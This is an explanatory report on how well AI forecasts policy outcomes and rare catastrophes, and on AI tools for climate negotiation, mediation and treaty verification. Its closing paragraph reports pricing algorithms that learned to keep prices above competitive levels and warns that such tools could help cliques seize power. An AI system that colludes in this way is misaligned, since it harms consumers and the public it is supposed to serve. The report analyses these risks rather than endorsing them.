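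FutureSearch uses a simpler method, instructing its system to imagine advising the decision-maker in person just before the choice and to forecast the outcome under each option, including other people's reactions. The company says this works only if a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the background, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. A foundation choosing whether to fund a project meets all four conditions, but a carbon tax usually does not, because hundreds of legislators decide, the vote may be a year away, and the next government can repeal it. The company reports no test of whether these causal forecasts are accurate.

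### Replaying a world a thousand times

Tournaments can't settle causal questions, because a country either passes a tax or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. AI has had trouble even with questions that are conditional but not causal. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood what a condition was. The experts he interviewed thought the best systems were still behind superforecasters on conditional questions in November 2026, but expected gradual improvement. The institute was working on a better measurement.

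In a computer game, however, researchers can save their progress, change one thing and play on. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, did this with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization in which computer-controlled societies build cities, discover technologies and fight wars. They stopped games at turn 60, gave language models a written report on the state of the world, and asked them about later turns. For the causal questions, they changed the saved game before continuing it, for example by making a society a republic or giving it 500 gold.

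Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on questions without a condition and 0.165 on questions with a condition that changed nothing. When the question involved the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, which is worse than always answering 50%. The conditional wording alone therefore does not explain the errors. Lee and colleagues call these experiments demonstrations, and the study is too small to measure causal skill in general.

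A larger study from November with the same title (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models. The team replayed each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from the same saved turn, using different random numbers each time. The share of replays in which an event happened gave its true probability to within a few percentage points, so the researchers could score a forecast against that probability instead of a single outcome.

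For the conditional questions, each model made a forecast, learned one true fact about later turns, and then revised the forecast. Where the fact mattered, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, the revised forecasts were no better than the originals. The revised forecasts were typically wrong by about 34 percentage points. Ignoring the fact and using the average from other games would have reduced the error to about 25 points, although the models had not seen those games.

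The models also had to forecast new infections in a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, so their forecasts did account for the policy having an effect. But real policies are usually partial, and the models' errors were about three times as large at 25% coverage as at 90%, where it is easy to predict that the outbreak will stop. Without any vaccine, only 7 of 24 models did better than a textbook epidemic equation using the same report.

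These results probably understate what AI can do, because Lee and colleagues requested the lowest reasoning setting available and tested general language models instead of purpose-built forecasters such as Cassi. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.90 with their scores on Metaculus's FutureEval, but general ability could explain success on both. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another Freeciv test, warns that performance on it does not validate policy recommendations for human societies. For now, it seems reasonable to give some weight to an AI system's prediction of the direction of a policy's effect, and much less to its estimate of the size. Where a good domain model exists, as it does for epidemics and the physical climate, governments should use it to estimate the size.

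### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

Few people have scored long-range forecasts. Many old forecasts were too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation, points out that even a precise one may depend on a statistic that is no longer reliable or available decades later. The best evidence comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to specialists in 1988 and 1997. The last deadlines for those questions passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

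Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether 40 borders or states would change through war, negotiation or secession. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly and have known causes, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

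*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the same team's reply to other scholars, also measured how well the forecasts ranked the cases. The measure is the probability that a case that changed had received a higher forecast than one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Subject | Brier score, specialists | Brier score, others | Ranking score at 5 years | Ranking score at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
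| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.98 specialists, 0.93 others | 0.97 specialists, 0.89 others |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

The nuclear specialists ranked countries almost as well 25 years ahead as five years ahead. On average, they gave Pakistan a 71% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons and North Korea 72%, compared with 51% and 52% from the other forecasters. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues agree with one commentator that nuclear programmes have more regular causes, since a country needs the technology and a reason to want the weapons, while borders change for many local reasons.

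The study shows that some long-range forecasting is possible, but the evidence is thin. The only new nuclear powers in it were India, Pakistan and North Korea, so the specialists' success depends on three countries. By its own account, the study also selected favourable questions from a fairly calm period. By analogy, a forecast of how many existing coal plants will still run in 2050 may deserve some trust, since power stations last for decades and their owners close them for fairly regular reasons. A forecast of which governments will still belong to a climate treaty in 2050 deserves much less.

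### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to extend such work to catastrophes with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts worked through four stages. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament had 172 questions, some with deadlines in 2024 and others in 2100.

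The median AI expert estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster estimated 0.38%. Half of the AI experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12%. Participants debated for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than a program that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views of the long-term risks, so it doesn't show whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

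The participants' largest surprises concerned AI. The table shows the probabilities that they had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

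One wrong belief about the pace of AI would produce all four mistakes, so they are not independent. But forecasters have kept making the same mistake. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI then solved one. Using AI forecasters has therefore not corrected the bias, and a government that relies on either kind of forecast without adjusting for it may prepare too late.

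Raising every forecast of technological change would not help either, because participants in the same tournament expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of CO2 from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but they captured only 0.01 million. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

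### Too few disasters to keep score

Estimates of rare events are hard to check even when plenty of time is available. Suppose disasters of some kind really have a 1% chance on each question, and two forecasters always say 1% and 3%. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by an average of

(0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004

per question. On a question where nothing happens, the 3% forecaster loses 0.0008 relative to the other. When a disaster happens, the 3% forecaster gains 0.0392. The standard deviation of this difference is about 0.004 per question, ten times the average difference. Over n independent questions the standard error is 0.004/√n, so a gap of two standard errors requires

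0.0004 = 2 × 0.004 / √n

This gives n = 400, so an office would need about 400 resolved questions, with about four disasters among them, to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence. Distinguishing a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.3% would take about 4,000 questions. Questions about 400 countries during one pandemic would not be enough, because their outcomes are not independent.

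Forecasters' records on hundreds of questions about floods, bank failures or coups can show who is accurate, but their records on human extinction can't. Until it happens every answer is No, and the forecaster who always said zero has the best record. Even when a disaster recurs, careless forecasters can have the best scores for a long time. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic or similar catastrophe. There is a 55% chance that none happens in 30 years, and in that case a forecaster who said 0% each year will score better than one who correctly said 2%.

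Simulations avoid this problem, at least for worlds that a computer can run many times. Lee and colleagues also ran Micropolis, a version of the city-building game SimCity, 1,000 times from each of 30 starting points. With that many runs, a single question is enough to show whether a 1% forecast or a 3% forecast is more accurate. On 940 questions about rare events, which happened in 1.5% of runs on average, all 24 models gave probabilities that were too high. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, and more capable models overestimated less.

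But the models guessed too low when asked how large a quantity might become. In Freeciv forecasts made 150 turns ahead, 56% of outcomes exceeded the level that the models gave only a 25% chance of exceeding. In forecasts made 20 weeks ahead for real measles outbreaks, recorded in US states between 1928 and 1962, 82% exceeded that level. A system can therefore overestimate the risk of a named disaster and underestimate how far an ordinary trend may run, and no single correction fixes both errors.

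### Should these probabilities guide policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. Estimates of asteroid risk draw on the first two, since astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and physics helps to extend the pattern to large ones. Nothing in the past resembles AI-caused extinction closely enough, and no accepted theory predicts how likely it is. Forecasters are left with their record of judgement, but success at forecasting elections is weak evidence of good judgement on such a different subject.

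They also argue that scores can't identify a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know every true probability, but the second never reports one below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about a trillion questions with the Brier score and about a hundred million with a logarithmic score.

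Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the experiment answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough for their answers to differ. If both answered the same questions, all with true chances below 1%, about 1,200 questions would be enough to produce a gap of two standard errors. So exaggeration is detectable in principle, as the Micropolis results also show. But this method can't test estimates of extinction, because there are no outcomes to score them against.

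Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives forecasters who are unsure a reason to choose a higher number, because the penalty is infinite for assigning zero probability to something that happens but tiny for overestimating the probability of a rare event.

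Their objection is ultimately about legitimacy. Limits on releasing AI models would burden particular people and companies, and in a liberal democracy a government owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, which a guess about the risk does not provide. These critics would instead choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of measurable AI milestones.

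One reader replied under the essay that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that they would increase the danger, as the essay claims. The reader thought policies should also do well if the risk is high. This is a strong reply, since a government that does nothing because the estimates are poor is still acting as if the risk were low. Sempere adds that people who give up forecasting may turn to scenario planning, which could be worse because scenarios can assume even more about what the future will look like, and there may be no sign that all of them are wrong.

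Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, by contrast proposes using AI forecasts to trigger regulation. An outside or government agency would run several forecasting models with read-only access to the leading laboratories' code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the probability of specific dangerous events, such as a biological disaster, 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. Better evidence and shorter forecasting periods answer part of the objection. But if the system worked well, there would be few disasters to score it on, so the agency would have to test it on milder events and hope that it was as good at forecasting disasters.

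Another reader pointed out that judging a policy requires an estimate of how much it would reduce the risk, while a probability of AI catastrophe already includes whatever people are expected to do about it. Climate modellers can compare a world with a policy to one without it. AI has no such clean baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable even without a policy, to sell them.

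Governments can avoid some of the dispute by calculating how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a measure to pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would cut by a tenth the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. It is worth buying if that chance is above

$10 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%

If the safeguard costs $100 billion, the threshold is 1%, and at $1 trillion it is 10%. People who put the risk at 0.4% and people who put it at 3% would both buy the cheapest version and reject the most expensive one, disagreeing only about the $100 billion version. The assumption that the safeguard removes a tenth of the risk is a causal forecast, and it may be the least reliable number in the calculation.

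Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an estimate of 3% can't justify a drastic policy on its own. It can still help policymakers decide what to study and which cheap precautions to take. The same is true of guesses about how climate change could indirectly cause extinction.

### What an office can check instead

The most practical substitute is to forecast and watch near-term indicators, meaning events that should happen by, say, 2030 if the danger is growing. In a project with 22 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a worried group that put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group that put it at 0.12%. It asked them to look for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would most change their minds.

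McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed this into a method. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asked which events would shift their estimates of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view. An indicator is informative if it has a reasonable chance of happening and the answer would make a large difference. For example, someone who puts the long-term risk at 1% might give a warning sign a 20% chance and expect to move to 4% if it appears. Their estimate must then fall to 0.25% if it doesn't appear, because

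0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1%

One of the best indicators was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do large-scale harm to people's rights, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting platforms. Even the best question tested supplied only about 6% of the information that a perfect indicator would. The scores measure only what would change eight people's minds, which may differ from what indicates the actual danger. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast four of the indicators and to say how each would affect the risk.

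Consistency checks need no waiting. If the risk stays at f per period and the periods are independent, the risk over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% yearly risk therefore becomes 63.4% over a century. The 1997 participants in Tetlock's study also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares their average answers with what their ten-year estimates imply if the risk is constant.

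| Period | Specialists said | Implied | Others said | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' averages are fairly consistent with each other, while the others' rise too slowly with time. The risk may not be constant, so an inconsistency calls for an explanation but doesn't prove a mistake. Consistent forecasts can also be wrong, since someone who says 20% every decade without any evidence can pass this check.

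The specialists did score better over the 25 years to 2022, when there was no nuclear war. But Tetlock and colleagues calculated that one nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed the result, giving the specialists a Brier score of 0.85 and the others 0.73. They recommend logarithmic scoring for such risks because it penalizes forecasters more heavily for dismissing a disaster that then happens. That seems right if missing a catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, but such scoring also strengthens the incentive to exaggerate risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

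An organiser can also use reciprocal scoring, as the persuasion tournament did, which rewards participants for predicting one another's answers. The hope is that careful people who study the same evidence will arrive at similar estimates, so that honest effort is the best way to predict them. Researchers found that it worked as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. If there is little evidence to study, however, the easiest way to predict the others is to repeat the last published median. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting system that would use such scores for claims about 2050 and label the scores provisional. An office should do the same, and treat agreement between forecasters as a sign that they share evidence or assumptions, not as a finding.

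### When the forecast changes the outcome

Publishing a forecast can alter the thing it describes. Suppose the chance of a famine is 30% if nobody expects one, and aid agencies respond to a published forecast p so that the chance falls to

0.30 − 0.5 × p

If the forecaster publishes 30%, the agencies act and the chance drops to 15%. The forecast was useful, but over many such cases the forecaster would appear to exaggerate the risk by a factor of two. A forecast of 20% would match the chance that remains after the agencies respond, because 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. It would be better calibrated but prompt less aid. A ministry that rewards forecasters only for calibration may therefore discourage the warnings that save the most lives.

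Other forecasts fulfil themselves. Imagine a climate treaty that has an 80% chance of taking effect if governments expect it to succeed, and a 20% chance if they expect it to fail. A widely trusted forecaster could publish either number and be well calibrated. Since accuracy gives no reason to prefer one number, whoever runs the system can influence the treaty by choosing which to publish. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and finds it worrying that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems behind them. The effect could grow if most governments consult the same few models, since they would all receive the same forecast at once.

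The usual solution is to forecast what would happen if nobody took further action. Sempere notes that such a forecast can't be checked once somebody does act. Climate scientists partly avoid the problem by stating the emissions path that each projection assumes, so Hausfather's team could still test the physics when emissions turned out differently. An office forecasting famine could similarly record the food shortage it expects, the aid it assumes, and how many people a given shortage would put at risk. If aid then doubles and the famine never comes, the office can still compare the harvest with its forecast.

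## Using AI to reach and keep agreements

Governments can all accept the same forecast and still not act on it. In November 2026, the UN climate talks in Antalya failed to agree on a proposed "pact", according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026) reported that the week before, negotiators were deadlocked on finance, fossil fuels and adaptation, and divided even over the timing of the next big IPCC assessment.

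To illustrate the free-rider problem, suppose each of four countries can cut its emissions for $6 billion, and each cut saves every country $2 billion in climate damage. A cut is then worth $8 billion to the world. The table shows one country's net gain, in billions of dollars.

| Other countries that cut | If this country cuts | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
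| 3 | 2 | 6 |

If all four countries cut emissions, each gains $2 billion, and if none does, each gains nothing. But whatever the others do, a country is $4 billion better off not cutting. Countries have the same incentive not to cut whenever one country's cut saves each of them between $1.5 billion and $6 billion, so a more precise estimate of the damage usually doesn't change their decision. A fine of more than $4 billion for not cutting would change it, but no higher authority can impose one on governments.

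Past agreements have mostly relied on goodwill. In *AI4GCC*, Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023) blame the failure of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on its lack of sanctions, noting that Canada's emissions rose by 25% instead of falling. Perry World House's *Climate Cooperation in Transition* notes that the United States has since left the Paris Agreement. AI could test an agreement's rules before anyone signs it, help the parties find terms they can accept, or check whether they keep their promises.

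### Regions that learn to bargain

RICE-N is the best-known attempt to test such rules with AI. In *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) modelled regional economies and a simple climate, much as Nordhaus's RICE model does, and had a reinforcement-learning program make each region's decisions. Each program sets its region's savings, emissions cuts, imports and tariffs. Its score depends on how much its own region's population consumes, so it gets no direct reward for helping other regions.

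The simulation moves in five-year steps, and the regions negotiate before each one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the two sets of negotiation rules that Zhang and colleagues compared. Under one of them, Bilateral Negotiation, each region offers every other region a deal, such as "I will avoid 30% of my emissions if you avoid 40% of yours". The other region accepts or rejects it. A region that accepts several deals must meet the most demanding one.

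The second set of rules, Basic Club, is based on Nordhaus's climate clubs and the European Union's carbon border tariff. Wozny's team introduced it in a 2023 competition, where it worked like this:

1. Each region proposes a level of emissions cuts, with higher numbers meaning deeper cuts.
2. The regions accept or reject one another's proposals. Each commits to the highest level it has accepted, and regions with the same level form a club.
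3. Club members charge a minimum tariff on goods from regions that cut less. A club at level 9, for example, charges a region at level 7 a tariff of at least 3, and would charge more if that region did less.
4. They also limit their tariffs on regions that cut as much or more. A club at level 6 charges a region at level 8 at most 2.
5. The economy and climate run for five years, and the regions meet again.

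Zhang and colleagues found that both sets of rules reduced warming significantly compared with no negotiation. Production fell slightly, and the regions shared the cost of cutting emissions more evenly. Rawat adds that clubs with border tariffs were self-sustaining in the cases tested, and that the two sets of rules led to clearly different climates and economies. Governments that argue only about targets may therefore be neglecting the equally important choice of bargaining rules.

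In the 2023 version, much of the benefit of negotiation depended on regions keeping their promises. Temperatures rose by 4.43 °C over about a century without negotiation and by 2.09 °C with Basic Club. When Wozny and colleagues let regions break their promises, the rise was 3.20 °C, so nearly half of the benefit disappeared. In the standard version, the program prevented regions from cutting less than they had promised, which no treaty can do. The team also found that RICE-N's tariffs did not affect the regions' scores as intended, so the 2.09 °C result is poor evidence that tariffs would keep a real club together.

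The cost to poorer countries is another concern. In 40 runs of the version with broken promises, regions with less advanced technology tended to pay more for emissions cuts (a correlation of −0.40), as did regions with less capital, though more weakly (−0.26). This is compatible with the 2025 result, because a deal can share costs more evenly than no deal and still burden poorer regions heavily. Wozny and colleagues recommend sharing technology and using the tariff revenue to help developing countries, but the simulation could not include either measure. Its regions also don't correspond to real countries.

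A conventional solver can show that its answer is optimal within the model, but Rawat points out that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this and may give a different answer when rerun with different random numbers. Anyone using RICE-N to choose between treaty designs should do many runs and check whether one design performs best in nearly all of them.

### How large should a penalty be?

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, Technical University of Denmark, October 2026) looks at penalties more closely. It adds negotiation to a simulation that Lassen's team had built around a fast copy of the climate model CICERO-SCM. In the simulation, four identical countries make decisions every year from 2016 to 2085.

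Each year has three stages. First, every country offers each of the others a deal, stating how much effort it will make to reduce methane and how much it wants in return. The options are none, half or full effort. Next, the countries accept or reject the offers. Finally, each one decides what it will actually do about energy, methane and land use, and how much to spend on protecting itself from climate damage. Its cost for the year is

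cost = climate damage + cost of its policies + penalty, if it broke a methane promise

The team first measured the temptation to free-ride. With medium climate damage and equal effort by all four countries, each country's cost was 21.78 in the model's units. If one country did less, its own cost fell to 21.69 and the cost to each of the others rose to 21.87. This tiny gain was enough to keep the learning programs from cooperating fully.

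They then trained the programs three times at each penalty level. The table gives the range of results for medium climate damage. The joint cost leaves out the penalties. "Equal effort" is a fixed plan in which all four countries do the same thing every year.

| Rule | Joint cost | Broken promises | Highest average effort promised | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 87.12 | – | – | 1.51 °C |
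| No penalty | 88.15–89.50 | – | – | 1.54–1.56 °C |
| Low penalty | 85.10–85.86 | 5–15 of 69 | 0.68 | 1.47–1.48 °C |
| Medium penalty | 85.25–85.57 | none | 0.83 | 1.47 °C |
| High penalty | 85.71–88.53 | none | 0.32 | 1.47–1.48 °C |

Promises without penalties did little to stop free-riding and led to a worse result than equal effort. Low and medium penalties did better than equal effort, which is possible because that fixed plan is not the best one available. With a high penalty, the countries broke no promises because they avoided making ambitious ones, and in the worst run their joint cost was higher than under equal effort. Peak warming hardly differed between the three penalty levels, so the high penalty did harm mainly by making cooperation more expensive and less dependable.

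This may be because programs that learn by trial and error break some promises by accident, so heavy fines teach them to promise very little. Governments face a similar problem, because a recession or an election can stop them from keeping a sincere promise.

Moll-Elsborg and colleagues call the study a proof of concept that supports conclusions about how such rules work, but not numerical predictions about countries. Real countries differ in income, climate damage, bargaining power and opportunities to cut emissions, and those differences dominate negotiations. Most real agreements also involve many countries at once and depend on transparency and reputation, while the simulation has deals between pairs and an automatic fine. Simulated warming peaks at about 1.5 °C, far below where current policies lead. The simulation also doesn't specify who would impose the fine. Punishing a trading partner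 is costly, so each country may prefer to leave it to the others, which is a second free-rider problem.

For now, these simulations are probably most useful for finding loopholes. A treaty secretariat could test draft rules on learning programs to see how they avoid their obligations, for example by proposing low targets or by making commitments only on the gases that are cheapest to cut. Negotiators could then consider whether a real government might do the same. A loophole found this way can be worth closing even if the simulated temperatures are wrong.

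### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

Negotiations can also fail because nobody finds wording that most of the parties would support. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments with a language-model mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

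1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, based on that person's opinion.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the winner, or a few of the top statements to vote on.
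5. Members criticise the winning statement, the system drafts revised versions in the same way, and the group votes again.

A round takes about 15 minutes. In the researchers' tests, the simulated election improved the result more than any other part of the system.

The way votes are counted can decide the outcome. Suppose three people would rate two statements from 0 to 6:

| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
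|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Statement A wins a ranked vote by two to one, but B has the higher average rating. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, partly because people can exaggerate how strongly they feel and partly because one person's rating of 5 may not mean the same as another's. But rankings don't show that the third person can't accept A at all. UN climate talks work by consensus, so a mediator there would need to look for statements like B.

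The trials involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards. The preference is modest, and speed may matter more, since the system wrote a statement in seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

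These results are far from showing that AI mediation could produce a treaty, because the participants represented only themselves and gave up nothing by agreeing. A well-worded statement can reveal existing common ground, but the four-country example involves no misunderstanding. Mediation is more likely to help when the parties disagree about what is fair or misjudge what the others want.

More recent work uses AI before and during discussions in which people still talk to one another. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 people in the United States to 391 groups of three to discuss a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar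 questions in writing or watched an unrelated video.

The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for discussion quality than the video groups. If scores follow a normal curve, the average chatbot group did better than about 62% of the video groups. The lead over the writing groups was almost as large (0.27), and the benefit was greatest in groups whose members disagreed. However, the same language model served as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased towards the style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked the scores against a second model's and, for 108 messages, against human judgement, and found them reliable.

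Automated moderation has been in use for longer. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that had hosted more than 30,000 people by the end of 2025. The platform manages the speaking queue and the agenda for groups of about 8 to 15, and privately encourages quiet members to speak, sometimes suggesting an argument the group has hardly discussed. The paper cites a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three cases.

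This is good evidence that software can run an orderly discussion, which would make it much cheaper to consult citizens about a climate plan. It is weaker evidence that software can help people reach agreement, because the platform's usual format does not ask them to agree. Gelauff and colleagues also regret that they have not managed to reproduce online the understanding people build over coffee breaks and shared meals at in-person meetings. Diplomats may lose even more by moving online, since they do much of their bargaining outside the formal sessions.

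An AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the limit on this kind of mediation, because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes giving each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. This would remove the limit, but people who never took part in the discussion may feel less bound by its result.

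Most public examples of AI in diplomacy involve one side using it for its own benefit. The Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev said in November 2026 that he used AI on draft peace agreements with Ukraine, asking how a text could better reflect Russia's position, according to 24 Канал's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026). He did not name the model. *How AI Is Changing War and Peace* (Williams, 2026) also lists more neutral uses, including planning for different scenarios, consulting the public during peace talks and monitoring ceasefires.

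### Sealed bids

Negotiators often hide what terms they would accept, and can miss a good deal as a result. Suppose country A would close its coal plants for $4 billion or more, and country B would pay up to $6 billion. Any price in between would suit both. But if A demands $7 billion and B offers $3 billion, each may conclude that the other isn't serious.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, suggest that AI could process such private information in complete confidence. They give only an outline, but a system might work in these steps:

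1. The parties agree on what is up for negotiation and how the system will divide any gains.
2. Each one privately tells the system its limits and priorities.
3. The system searches for packages that every party would prefer to having no deal.
4. It shows them one package, or a few, and deletes the private information.
5. The governments accept, reject or amend the proposal.

In the coal example, the system could propose the midpoint, $5 billion, without revealing either country's limit to the other. Its larger advantage would be in searching through possible agreements. A treaty with 20 clauses and three possible versions of each has about 3.5 billion combinations, and human negotiators can discuss perhaps a few dozen of them.

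Keeping the limits secret doesn't stop either side from lying about them, though. If A claims that it needs $5.5 billion, the midpoint rises to $5.75 billion. If B also understates its limit and says it will pay at most $4.5 billion, the system finds no deal. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller both have private limits, and either limit could turn out to be the higher, no voluntary system can guarantee every worthwhile deal without outside money. A more capable AI can't change that result, but it may still find many deals that people would miss.

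### Checking a promise without seeing the secrets

Some agreements fail because no party trusts the others to comply, and none will let foreign inspectors into its factories or computer centres. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose AI inspectors that would report violations without revealing anything else. Such inspectors could be useful for agreements on weapons or on slowing AI development, where secrets are especially valuable.

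Part of checking an agreement needs only arithmetic. For example, three steel plants might promise to emit no more than 25 units in total but want to keep their individual emissions secret. Each plant splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the other plants.

| Plant | True emissions | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
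| A | 5 | 12 | −9 | 2 |
| B | 7 | −3 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 10 | −2 |
| Sum of parts | 21 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Each plant publishes only the sum of the parts it holds. The published sums of 10, 7 and 4 add up to 21, so everyone can see that the plants have met the limit, and no plant has revealed its own figure. (A real system would draw the parts from a far larger range of numbers. Two plants could still work out the third's emissions by pooling what they know.)

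The method protects secrets but doesn't catch lies, since plant C could enter 5 instead of 9. An AI inspector would have to compare each figure with other evidence, such as meter readings, fuel deliveries and satellite images. It could do this in the following way:

1. The parties agree on one narrow question, such as whether a plant's fuel use matches its reported emissions.
2. Experts from every side examine the inspection program and record a digital fingerprint of it, so that nobody can replace it unnoticed.
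3. The program runs at the plant on a sealed computer that can send out only "consistent" or "not consistent".
4. The computer deletes the data after sending its answer.
5. If the answer is "not consistent", human inspectors investigate under rules agreed in advance.

The last step matters because violations may be rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 plants cheat, and the program catches four of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest plants. About ten of its roughly 14 alarms will be false. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some treaty provisions. With these error rates, automatic fines would mostly punish honest plants, and the Danish simulations suggest that countries facing heavy fines would promise less. It seems better to use the program to choose which plants people check, and to let those people decide on any penalty.

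### Cartels, steering and unequal tools

A climate club and a price-fixing cartel work in much the same way, since both reward members for sticking together and punish those that don't. Rawat cites research from 2020 in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Better tools for finding deals and checking promises would also help companies fix prices, or help officers who don't trust one another plan a coup. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that such tools could help cliques gain and keep power.

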